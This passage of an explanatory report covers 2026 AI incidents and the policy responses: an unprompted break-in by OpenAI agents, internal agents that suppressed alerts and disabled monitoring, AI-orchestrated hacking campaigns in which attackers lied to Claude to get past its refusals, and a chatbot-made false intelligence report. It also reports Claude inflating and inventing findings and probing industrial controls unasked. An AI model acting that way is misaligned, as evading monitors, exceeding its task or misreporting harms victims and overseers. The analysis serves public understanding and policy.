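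Other developers did not immediately follow OpenAI's pause. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it would be wrong to count it as a direct response to the July break-in. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone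 dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, which does not bind other companies.

### Two open letters

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public signatory list that a GitHub user saved that day, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 and OpenAI employees for 330, with most of the rest from Google and Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier"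 Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

The signatories would have to carry out any slowdown, and many work for direct competitors, so their signatures are better evidence of concern than another statement from outside critics would have been. But they gave up little by signing. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This response left the timing to the US government, which had not agreed to lead any such work.

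In the second letter, on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, urges every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and governments to pay for protection at hospitals and water utilities. The signatories also write that AI companies should provide defenders with funding, training and access to their models, but none of them promises a sum of money or a date.

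News reports linked this letter to the summer's escapes from test environments, but the letter doesn't mention them. It mainly describes the danger of human attackers with better tools. Only a few of the measures it requests, such as making AI agents traceable and having companies share what they know about continuous monitoring, would have helped much against OpenAI's own agents. Several of the signatories also sell the AI tools that the letter recommends.

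### Inquiries and a lawsuit

State officials acted faster than Congress. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 21 August, Alabama opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

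Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, began an inquiry in the second week of September. He asked OpenAI for internal messages and technical records by 1 October and accused it of giving the outside investigators too little to work with, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He also asked Altman who is liable when AI goes rogue. The inquiry appears to have produced no public findings by early December.

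California took the strongest action when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and had misled the public about safety. He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

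Public nuisance is an old and broad legal idea, and it suits this case because it does not depend on the thresholds for casualties and losses in California's AI law. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will be under a binding order without any new legislation. But the case had just begun in December, and an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Members of Congress introduced at least six relevant bills between July and November. None had become law by the end of November.

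| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (Democrat) | Set up testing before release and voluntary incident reports | Introduced 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep a way to shut models down, and let the government order its use | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Create federal oversight of frontier AI and limit state rules | New outline on 19 November, without bill text |
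| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | Make developers build in a shutdown that humans control | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler (Republican), Gottheimer (Democrat) | Set federal standards for identifying, monitoring and stopping agents | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Introduced in September |

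The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the break-in that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Act applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could exempt a new model during the months when people know least about it. Representative Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, and he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

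The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders was still calling for the full ban in early December.

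Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not have required the companies' evaluators to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said it would rewrite it.

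On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the call has not yet produced binding rules.

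### How much the break-in changed

The break-in's influence is clearest where people acted on its details. OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring rules fix faults that the agents exploited, and the state inquiries and the California suit would almost certainly not exist without it. The break-in may also have brought out new evidence by leading other companies to check their own records, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

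By September, the effects of the break-in were hard to separate from those of other events. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month with a widely read warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hawley opened his inquiry the same week and quoted Coxon in his letter. The inquiry came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only two weeks after its technical report, so both the report and the resignation may have prompted it. Days later, Amodei said the industry should slow down and that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Coxon had signed the July letter, so he was worried well before he left, but his signature doesn't show whether the break-in was the reason.

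In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the broadcaster CNN, among others. Federal officials concluded that the outages were unrelated and that no cyberattack caused them. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the outages still added to public concern about AI. Events with no established connection to AI can therefore push opinion in the same direction as a real AI incident, which makes the real incident's effect harder to measure.

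Polls don't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reports that 64% of US adults held that view. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). An advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that 81% of voters in its own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. All three figures date from after the break-in, and measuring a change would require asking similar samples the same question before and after 21 July.

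### Takeover risk or cyber defence

Governments and companies mostly worked on the security of tests and networks. Measures against a takeover, such as the Sanders and Casar ban or the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked for, remained proposals. This is roughly what one would expect after an incident in which the agents showed great skill at hacking and little interest in power. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, dismissed the debate about kill switches because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he argued for mandatory monitoring instead. He was in effect applying the weakest-link argument to a bill, reasoning that a defence against an ability can wait while AI systems lack it.

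The two aims overlap more than this suggests. In the route to takeover that Ajeya Cotra described in August, hidden agents first have to keep running inside an AI company without being noticed. Better monitoring of the company's own agents would make that harder, whatever the company's reason for installing it. OpenAI also now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which concerns motives as well as security. But in October, according to Boone's account of Bonta's complaint, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The report came after the new safeguards were announced, and it suggests that monitoring alone would not stop agents that set out to defeat it.

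Government measures also look slow compared with the forecasts. Cotra expected agents to be capable of a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027, and Amodei's range for when a swarm could take over the internet begins in March. Even if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act in the last week of December and the president signed it immediately, the Department of Homeland Security would have until late March to write the rules.

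## Hacking campaigns run by people with AI agents

In two well-documented hacking campaigns in 2025 and 2026, people decided what to steal and used AI agents to do most of the work, unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry out.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

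Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through the data. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers had to lie to it about the purpose.

In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At two or three minutes of human attention per hour of AI work, one person could in principle run about twenty intrusions at once.

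That person would also have had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It hindered this group less, because they could tell a password was false as soon as they tried it.

The damage is hard to judge, since Anthropic did not name the victims or say how much data the group took. It banned accounts as it found them during ten days of investigation. But it saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, so some of the spying may have continued.

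The figure of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic alone, which inferred it partly from the speed of the requests (several per second at the peak). It measures effort, so ten minutes that a person spends choosing a victim count for very little, even though that is the most important decision.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A few months later, an unknown hacker, apparently working alone, used two commercial AI services to break into Mexican government networks. The Israeli company Gambit Security found out because the hacker's conversations with Claude were publicly accessible online. Without those conversations, the break-in might have looked like an ordinary data theft by a skilled team.

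*Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's findings by another security company, SOCRadar, lists nine victims. They include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and the water utility of Monterrey. The intrusions lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

Claude generated about 75% of the commands that the hacker ran remotely. Over 34 sessions, the hacker made 1,088 requests and Claude carried out 5,317 commands, or about five per request. The hacker also fed data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on them. But Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply when the hacker tried to break the company's rules. Both accounts could be true if the tools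 refused only some of the requests.

The hacker had been preparing since November and wanted the identities of as many government employees as possible, but left more of the choices to the AI than the Chinese group had. The hacker asked Claude which other agencies might hold such data, and also needed it to explain unfamiliar systems.

Claude made technical mistakes but corrected many of them quickly, in one case revising a script eight times in seven minutes. For Anthropic, the worse failure was that Claude helped at all. Claude warned early on that the requests looked malicious, and it occasionally refused later ones. But at the tax authority, its first commands on a live government server came only 40 minutes after its first refusal.

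Gambit puts the theft at 150 gigabytes. It included data from 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records from Mexico City. Both figures exceed Mexico's population, so they can't be counts of people. The hacker also took files on 17,000 domestic violence victims in the state of Jalisco, who may be the people most endangered by the theft. The hacker built a system for forging tax certificates with real government data. When Bloomberg reported the breach in February, it was unclear whether the hacker had done anything with the stolen identities.

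Several of the agencies dispute Gambit's account. The tax authority found no evidence in its access logs of a breach, the electoral institute said it had identified none, and Jalisco denied that its systems were breached. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but this doesn't contradict Gambit, because Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the break-in there to January 2026.

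Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to tell a dramatic story. But Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion and also concluded that Claude had done most of the technical work. Anthropic also investigated and banned the accounts. The main account is therefore fairly reliable, though the totals for stolen records are less certain.

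### Who supplied which abilities

The table goes through the six abilities in the sample full set and shows who supplied each one.

| Ability | Espionage campaign | Mexican breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude, with GPT-4.1 analysing what it found |
| Getting free of the developer, and getting money and machines | The group supplied accounts and equipment | The hacker supplied accounts and equipment |
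| Persuading people | Not needed | Not needed |
| A weapon that could defeat an army | Not needed | Not needed |
| Long-range planning and concealment | Mostly people, though Claude kept track of the work over several days | The hacker, with suggestions from Claude about where to go next |
| Running physical industry | Not needed | Not needed |

Claude was strong in one of the abilities in the table and helped a little with another, which was enough for this campaign. Its poor judgement about what it had found would have been a serious handicap for an AI working alone against the world. In this campaign a person could check the results, much as the experienced criminal in the invented extortion scheme took over the step that the AI did badly.

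The Mexican case is the more worrying of the two. A state-backed espionage group could presumably have hired more hackers, so Claude mainly saved it time and labour. The hacker in Mexico seems to have gained skills as well. Many more people would like to rob a tax authority than know how to, and AI agents increase the number who know how.

### What a catastrophe would require

Both campaigns stole information, and neither is known to have killed anyone. Hackers would probably have to interrupt an essential service, such as electricity or clean water, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is California's threshold for a catastrophe.

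Hackers disrupted energy supplies before AI agents were available. In 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2016, hackers briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, though they had meant to cause longer-lasting damage. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The company itself then stopped the pipeline, and it paid the criminals $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol and bought more than they needed.

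The Colonial attack disrupted more of daily life than the much more sophisticated attacks in Ukraine, even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. The worst damage came from the company's reaction, and the same might be true of an AI-assisted attack. None of the three attacks came close to causing mass casualties, largely because the operators restored service before people ran out of anything essential. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to reach the machinery and do damage that takes weeks to repair, in many places at once.

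The Monterrey intrusion shows how AI might help with the first of these. The hacker had shown no interest in the equipment that moves the city's water and no real knowledge of it. While surveying the utility's office network, Claude picked out a server with links to the industrial controls, judged it an important target and looked for a way in, though nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the hacker ever reached the controls. SOCRadar gives much of the credit to the utility's well-maintained software and careful handling of passwords.

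Dragos adds that AI models had not introduced any new methods of industrial sabotage, and that it had not seen attackers use autonomous agents to disrupt infrastructure. These findings give some reason for less alarm, but they predate OpenAI's Astra, and a similar attempt with a model that strong might succeed.

Attackers have already hit many places at once. They attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to Vicens's *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (2026). The attack knocked out industrial controllers, according to Stanciuc's *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its own systems, according to the Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), and Shea's *Minnesota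 water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (2026) put the number of states at seven. Michigan's systems all kept operating, however. Minnesota officials were not asking residents to change their drinking-water habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026).

Nobody appears to have confirmed that AI played any part in the Minnesota attack, and the attackers may not have needed it. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, into a group with links to Iran. The group spent 18 months preparing to tamper with industrial controllers, including some at American water utilities, and could reach them because their owners had left them exposed to the internet. AI would help attackers more by letting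 them work faster and hit more of these targets than by adding skill.

The attackers' motives also limited the harm. Spies usually want to keep their access, which sabotage would reveal, and thieves want to get paid without attracting a government's attention. But a country at war has a reason to cause damage for its own sake. It could use access that its spies gained quietly in peacetime for sabotage, and the humans who approve each step would no longer limit the harm.

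The cyberattack clause in California's definition of an AI catastrophe applies only where meaningful human oversight is missing. If people approved the main steps, as the Chinese group did, an attack that cost its victims $5 billion might not count, even if AI did nine-tenths of the work.

### AI for defence and the delay in repairs

Anthropic argues in its report that it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way, because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. The argument has some force, since Hugging Face used an AI model to contain the July break-in, and an AI that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners.

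AI has helped people find more flaws. By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

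The number of flaws useful to attackers has roughly doubled because more flaws are being discovered, even though each one is no more likely to be useful. The steady percentage means about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied to 2025's total.

Some companies are fixing security flaws very quickly. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere, repairs lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 22 reported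 flaws for each one marked fixed, although the ledger may not list every repair.

The weakest-link argument works against defenders here. To make a flaw harmless, someone has to find it, write a fix, release it and install it on every affected machine, so the whole process is only as fast as its slowest step. AI has made finding flaws far faster, but thousands of organisations still have to install the fixes, and an attacker needs only one that has fallen behind. The hacker in Mexico exploited 20 flaws that were already in public catalogues, and some of the government systems were so old that they no longer received support.

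Large technology companies may well come out ahead of hackers with AI agents, but small public bodies probably won't for at least some years, because many have little money or staff for security. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support in August for stricter oversight of water utilities and more funding for them. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported in December that researchers considered the group behind the new activity more capable than before.

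### Why repeated attacks may not serve as a warning

Anthropic called the Chinese campaign the first of its kind in November 2025, but by February 2026 Bloomberg was calling the Mexican breach the latest example of a trend. Bloomberg also reported that hackers with AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewall devices, which guard the edges of networks, in dozens of countries. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers suspected state hackers, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and a network of fake dating apps.

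People who expect such attacks have little reason to change their minds when another one happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little:

odds after the event = odds before it × (probability of the event if the first view is right ÷ its probability if the second view is right).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI hacking will lead to a catastrophe and an 80% chance that it will remain manageable. Another serious breach within a year is 99% likely if the first view is right and 95% likely if the second is. When the breach happens, the minister's 20% should rise to about 20.7%. Ten such breaches, each with the same two probabilities, would raise it only to 27%. A single event that was 20% likely on the first view and only 2% likely on the second would raise it from 20% to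 71%.

The minister in this example is right to treat an expected breach as weak evidence. The danger is that attacks get gradually worse while each one seems too similar to the last to be surprising.

Blame also tends to fall on the attacker. The Minnesota attack began five days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, when people might easily have suspected AI, but attention went to Iran. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reported that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without giving direct evidence that it was responsible. Within three weeks of the attack, McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, was asking whether it was part of the war with Iran. Even if investigators eventually found that AI agents had carried out most of the attack, the public would probably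 still see it, with good reason, as something hostile people did.

The usual remedies are better security and more AI for defence. Anthropic ended its account of the espionage campaign by urging security teams to experiment with AI, and the companies that signed August's open letter on cyber defence gave similar advice. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a water utility, and may prevent a good deal of harm. But it makes each attack a reason to buy more capable AI, so it does little to slow the development of systems that could one day attempt a takeover.

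A bad enough attack could change this. The White House got involved within days when the Colonial Pipeline attack led to petrol queues, and several weeks without water in a large city might persuade people that AI defences could not keep up with AI attacks. But an attack that severe would be most likely during a war or an international crisis, when a government would be facing an enemy and have a strong incentive to put more AI into its armed forces.

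## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report was false because the analyst who prepared it had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error shortly before the boarding was due to start. Unlike in the Mexican and Chinese hacking campaigns, nobody was using AI to steal or spy.

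The incident stayed secret until 18 September, when *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) described it based on accounts from anonymous sources.

### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and was studying intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of CNN's story. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and gave the wrong answer about the cargo.

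The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the result. This second step may have mattered as much as the first, because officers routinely act on documents in that format, while many people would doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that this report was formatted like any other.

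Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its way.

The Maritime Executive gives no reason for the closer look, so it is unclear whether the safeguards worked. They did, though rather late, if someone reviews the intelligence before every boarding. But the United States may just have been lucky that one officer happened to have doubts.

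CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

### What the sources said and what officials confirmed

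No official appears to have confirmed the incident on the record. The passages from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) also show that some parts of the story have more support than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
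| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Any of the above | No named official |

A Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, citing operational security, but said the department remained committed to verifying intelligence rigorously, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). China had not commented by 19 September. On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred CNN and two other news organisations from the White House over what he called fake news. He did not say whether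 this story was one of his reasons.

The Pentagon says it never comments on such matters, so its silence is weak evidence either way. Four sources agree on the outline, so the military probably did prepare to intercept a ship because of a faulty report, but the claim that this almost started a war is one person's judgement.

Every other account relies on CNN's story, so errors are hard to correct. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the mistake, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the intelligence report and other officials found the mistake.

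On 21 September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the ship incident and find out whether similar failures had gone undisclosed. The senators were relying on press reports, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). On 29 October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, requested a private briefing by 11 November in a letter that cited the ship but mainly concerned Trump's own use of chatbots, according to Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). Neither request appears to have produced a public finding by early December.

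### A disaster that needs very little AI

The chatbot needed none of the six abilities in the sample full set. It had no weapons and did not hack anything, make a long-range plan or try to persuade anyone. It only produced a fluent answer drawn from several sources, which people believed. The organisation around it supplied secret data, an official format, armed personnel and aircraft.

The AI was dangerous because it could not recognise that the evidence did not support its answer. The weakest-link argument is not reassuring about this kind of harm, because people can start to trust an AI before it is good at everything, or even at intelligence analysis. According to Ynet, CNN drew a similar contrast with technology executives' recent warnings, and considered people making momentous decisions based on false information from AI a more immediate danger than AI going out of control.

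Human analysts also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. With AI, analysts can produce false reports faster and in greater numbers. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

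Better AI should make fewer mistakes of this type, but that doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts write 1,000 reports a year with AI, 2% contain a serious error, and colleagues catch 90% of those errors. Two bad reports get through. Now suppose a better model makes serious errors a tenth as often, so analysts use it for 10,000 reports a year, and colleagues trust it more and catch only half the errors. Ten bad reports get through. The improvement helps only if people keep checking as carefully and don't expand their use of AI faster than it improves.

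A more capable AI could also pose a danger that this chatbot did not. A misaligned AI trying to make two countries fight would benefit from working for an organisation that launches aircraft based on an unchecked report. It would need better judgement than the chatbot had to write false reports that could still be believed after a closer look.

### The school in Minab

The ship incident killed nobody, but misplaced trust in an AI system may already have contributed to many deaths in the same war. An American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 123 children, according to the letter from Raskin and Garcia. That is more than twice California's casualty threshold for an AI catastrophe.

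The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says in its headline that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's first AI projects, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had declined so much over two decades that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

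It is harder to attribute this error to AI than the one about the ship, because the chatbot introduced the falsehood about the cargo, whereas old data about Minab could have misled a human planner too. Raskin and Garcia asked whether advice from a chatbot had played a part, but did not assert that it had. Shanahan's complaint suggests how AI might still have made things worse. If a command has too few people to check its targets, software that picks thousands of them leaves more unchecked.

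### How far the ship incident was from a war

For the false report to cause a war, people would have had to make several more decisions, each of which could have ended the crisis:

- A commander would have had to order the boarding to go ahead.
- The ship's crew would have had to resist, or the boarding party to open fire, for anyone to die at this stage.
- After a search found no nuclear components, American leaders would have had to hold on to the ship or refuse to admit the mistake.
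- Chinese leaders would have had to respond with force, and not with a protest, trade measures or a demand for compensation.
- American leaders would have had to strike back, and both governments would then have had to keep fighting when they could have negotiated.

Past confrontations suggest that most such crises end well before the last step. The Yinhe affair angered China but led to no fighting. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for nearly two weeks, but neither country attacked the other. The two governments were also talking to each other in 2026. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, and Xi was due in Washington on 24 September.

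Suppose the boarding had gone ahead, with a 10% chance that somebody died, a 10% chance that China then used force and a 20% chance that the fighting spread from there. These invented figures give a 1 in 500 chance of war. "Almost started a war" would be an exaggeration, but that is still far too high a risk of war between two nuclear powers to take on one unchecked report, and fifty such boardings would raise it to nearly 10%. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, which does not report how close any of them came to a military operation.

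### Why a lucky escape can make people feel safer

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations handle risk, found that people often take a near miss as a sign of safety, even though it exposes a weakness that could have led to disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager who had cut corners under time pressure on an uncrewed space mission. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the same flaw ruined the mission because the sun was in the wrong position.

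Participants judged the manager by the result and ignored how much of it was luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and both well above the one whose mission failed, although the manager's decisions were the same every time.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a narrow escape also changes what people do next. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might disable it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, because the storm felt less dangerous.

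Later work found a limit to this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

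The studies share two authors, and people may behave differently in a real storm than when answering questions about an imaginary one. The airline data make the finding more convincing, since airlines have strong reasons to learn. The experiments also concern lucky escapes, whereas a check stopped the boarding. If that check was routine, officers would be right to take some comfort from it.

CNN's source saw the ship incident as a war that almost happened, while The Maritime Executive wrote that because someone caught the error in time, "it was merely a misuse of resources". An officer who agreed with The Maritime Executive would see little reason to change anything.

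### Months of secrecy

People outside the military could not draw either lesson until September, and decisions about military AI continued in the meantime. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Warren wrote the letter in July, before one of the most relevant examples of what could go wrong became public.

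Defense One (2026) reported that Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in August that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. The false report about the ship had come from an analyst in his own command, and no hostile actor was involved.

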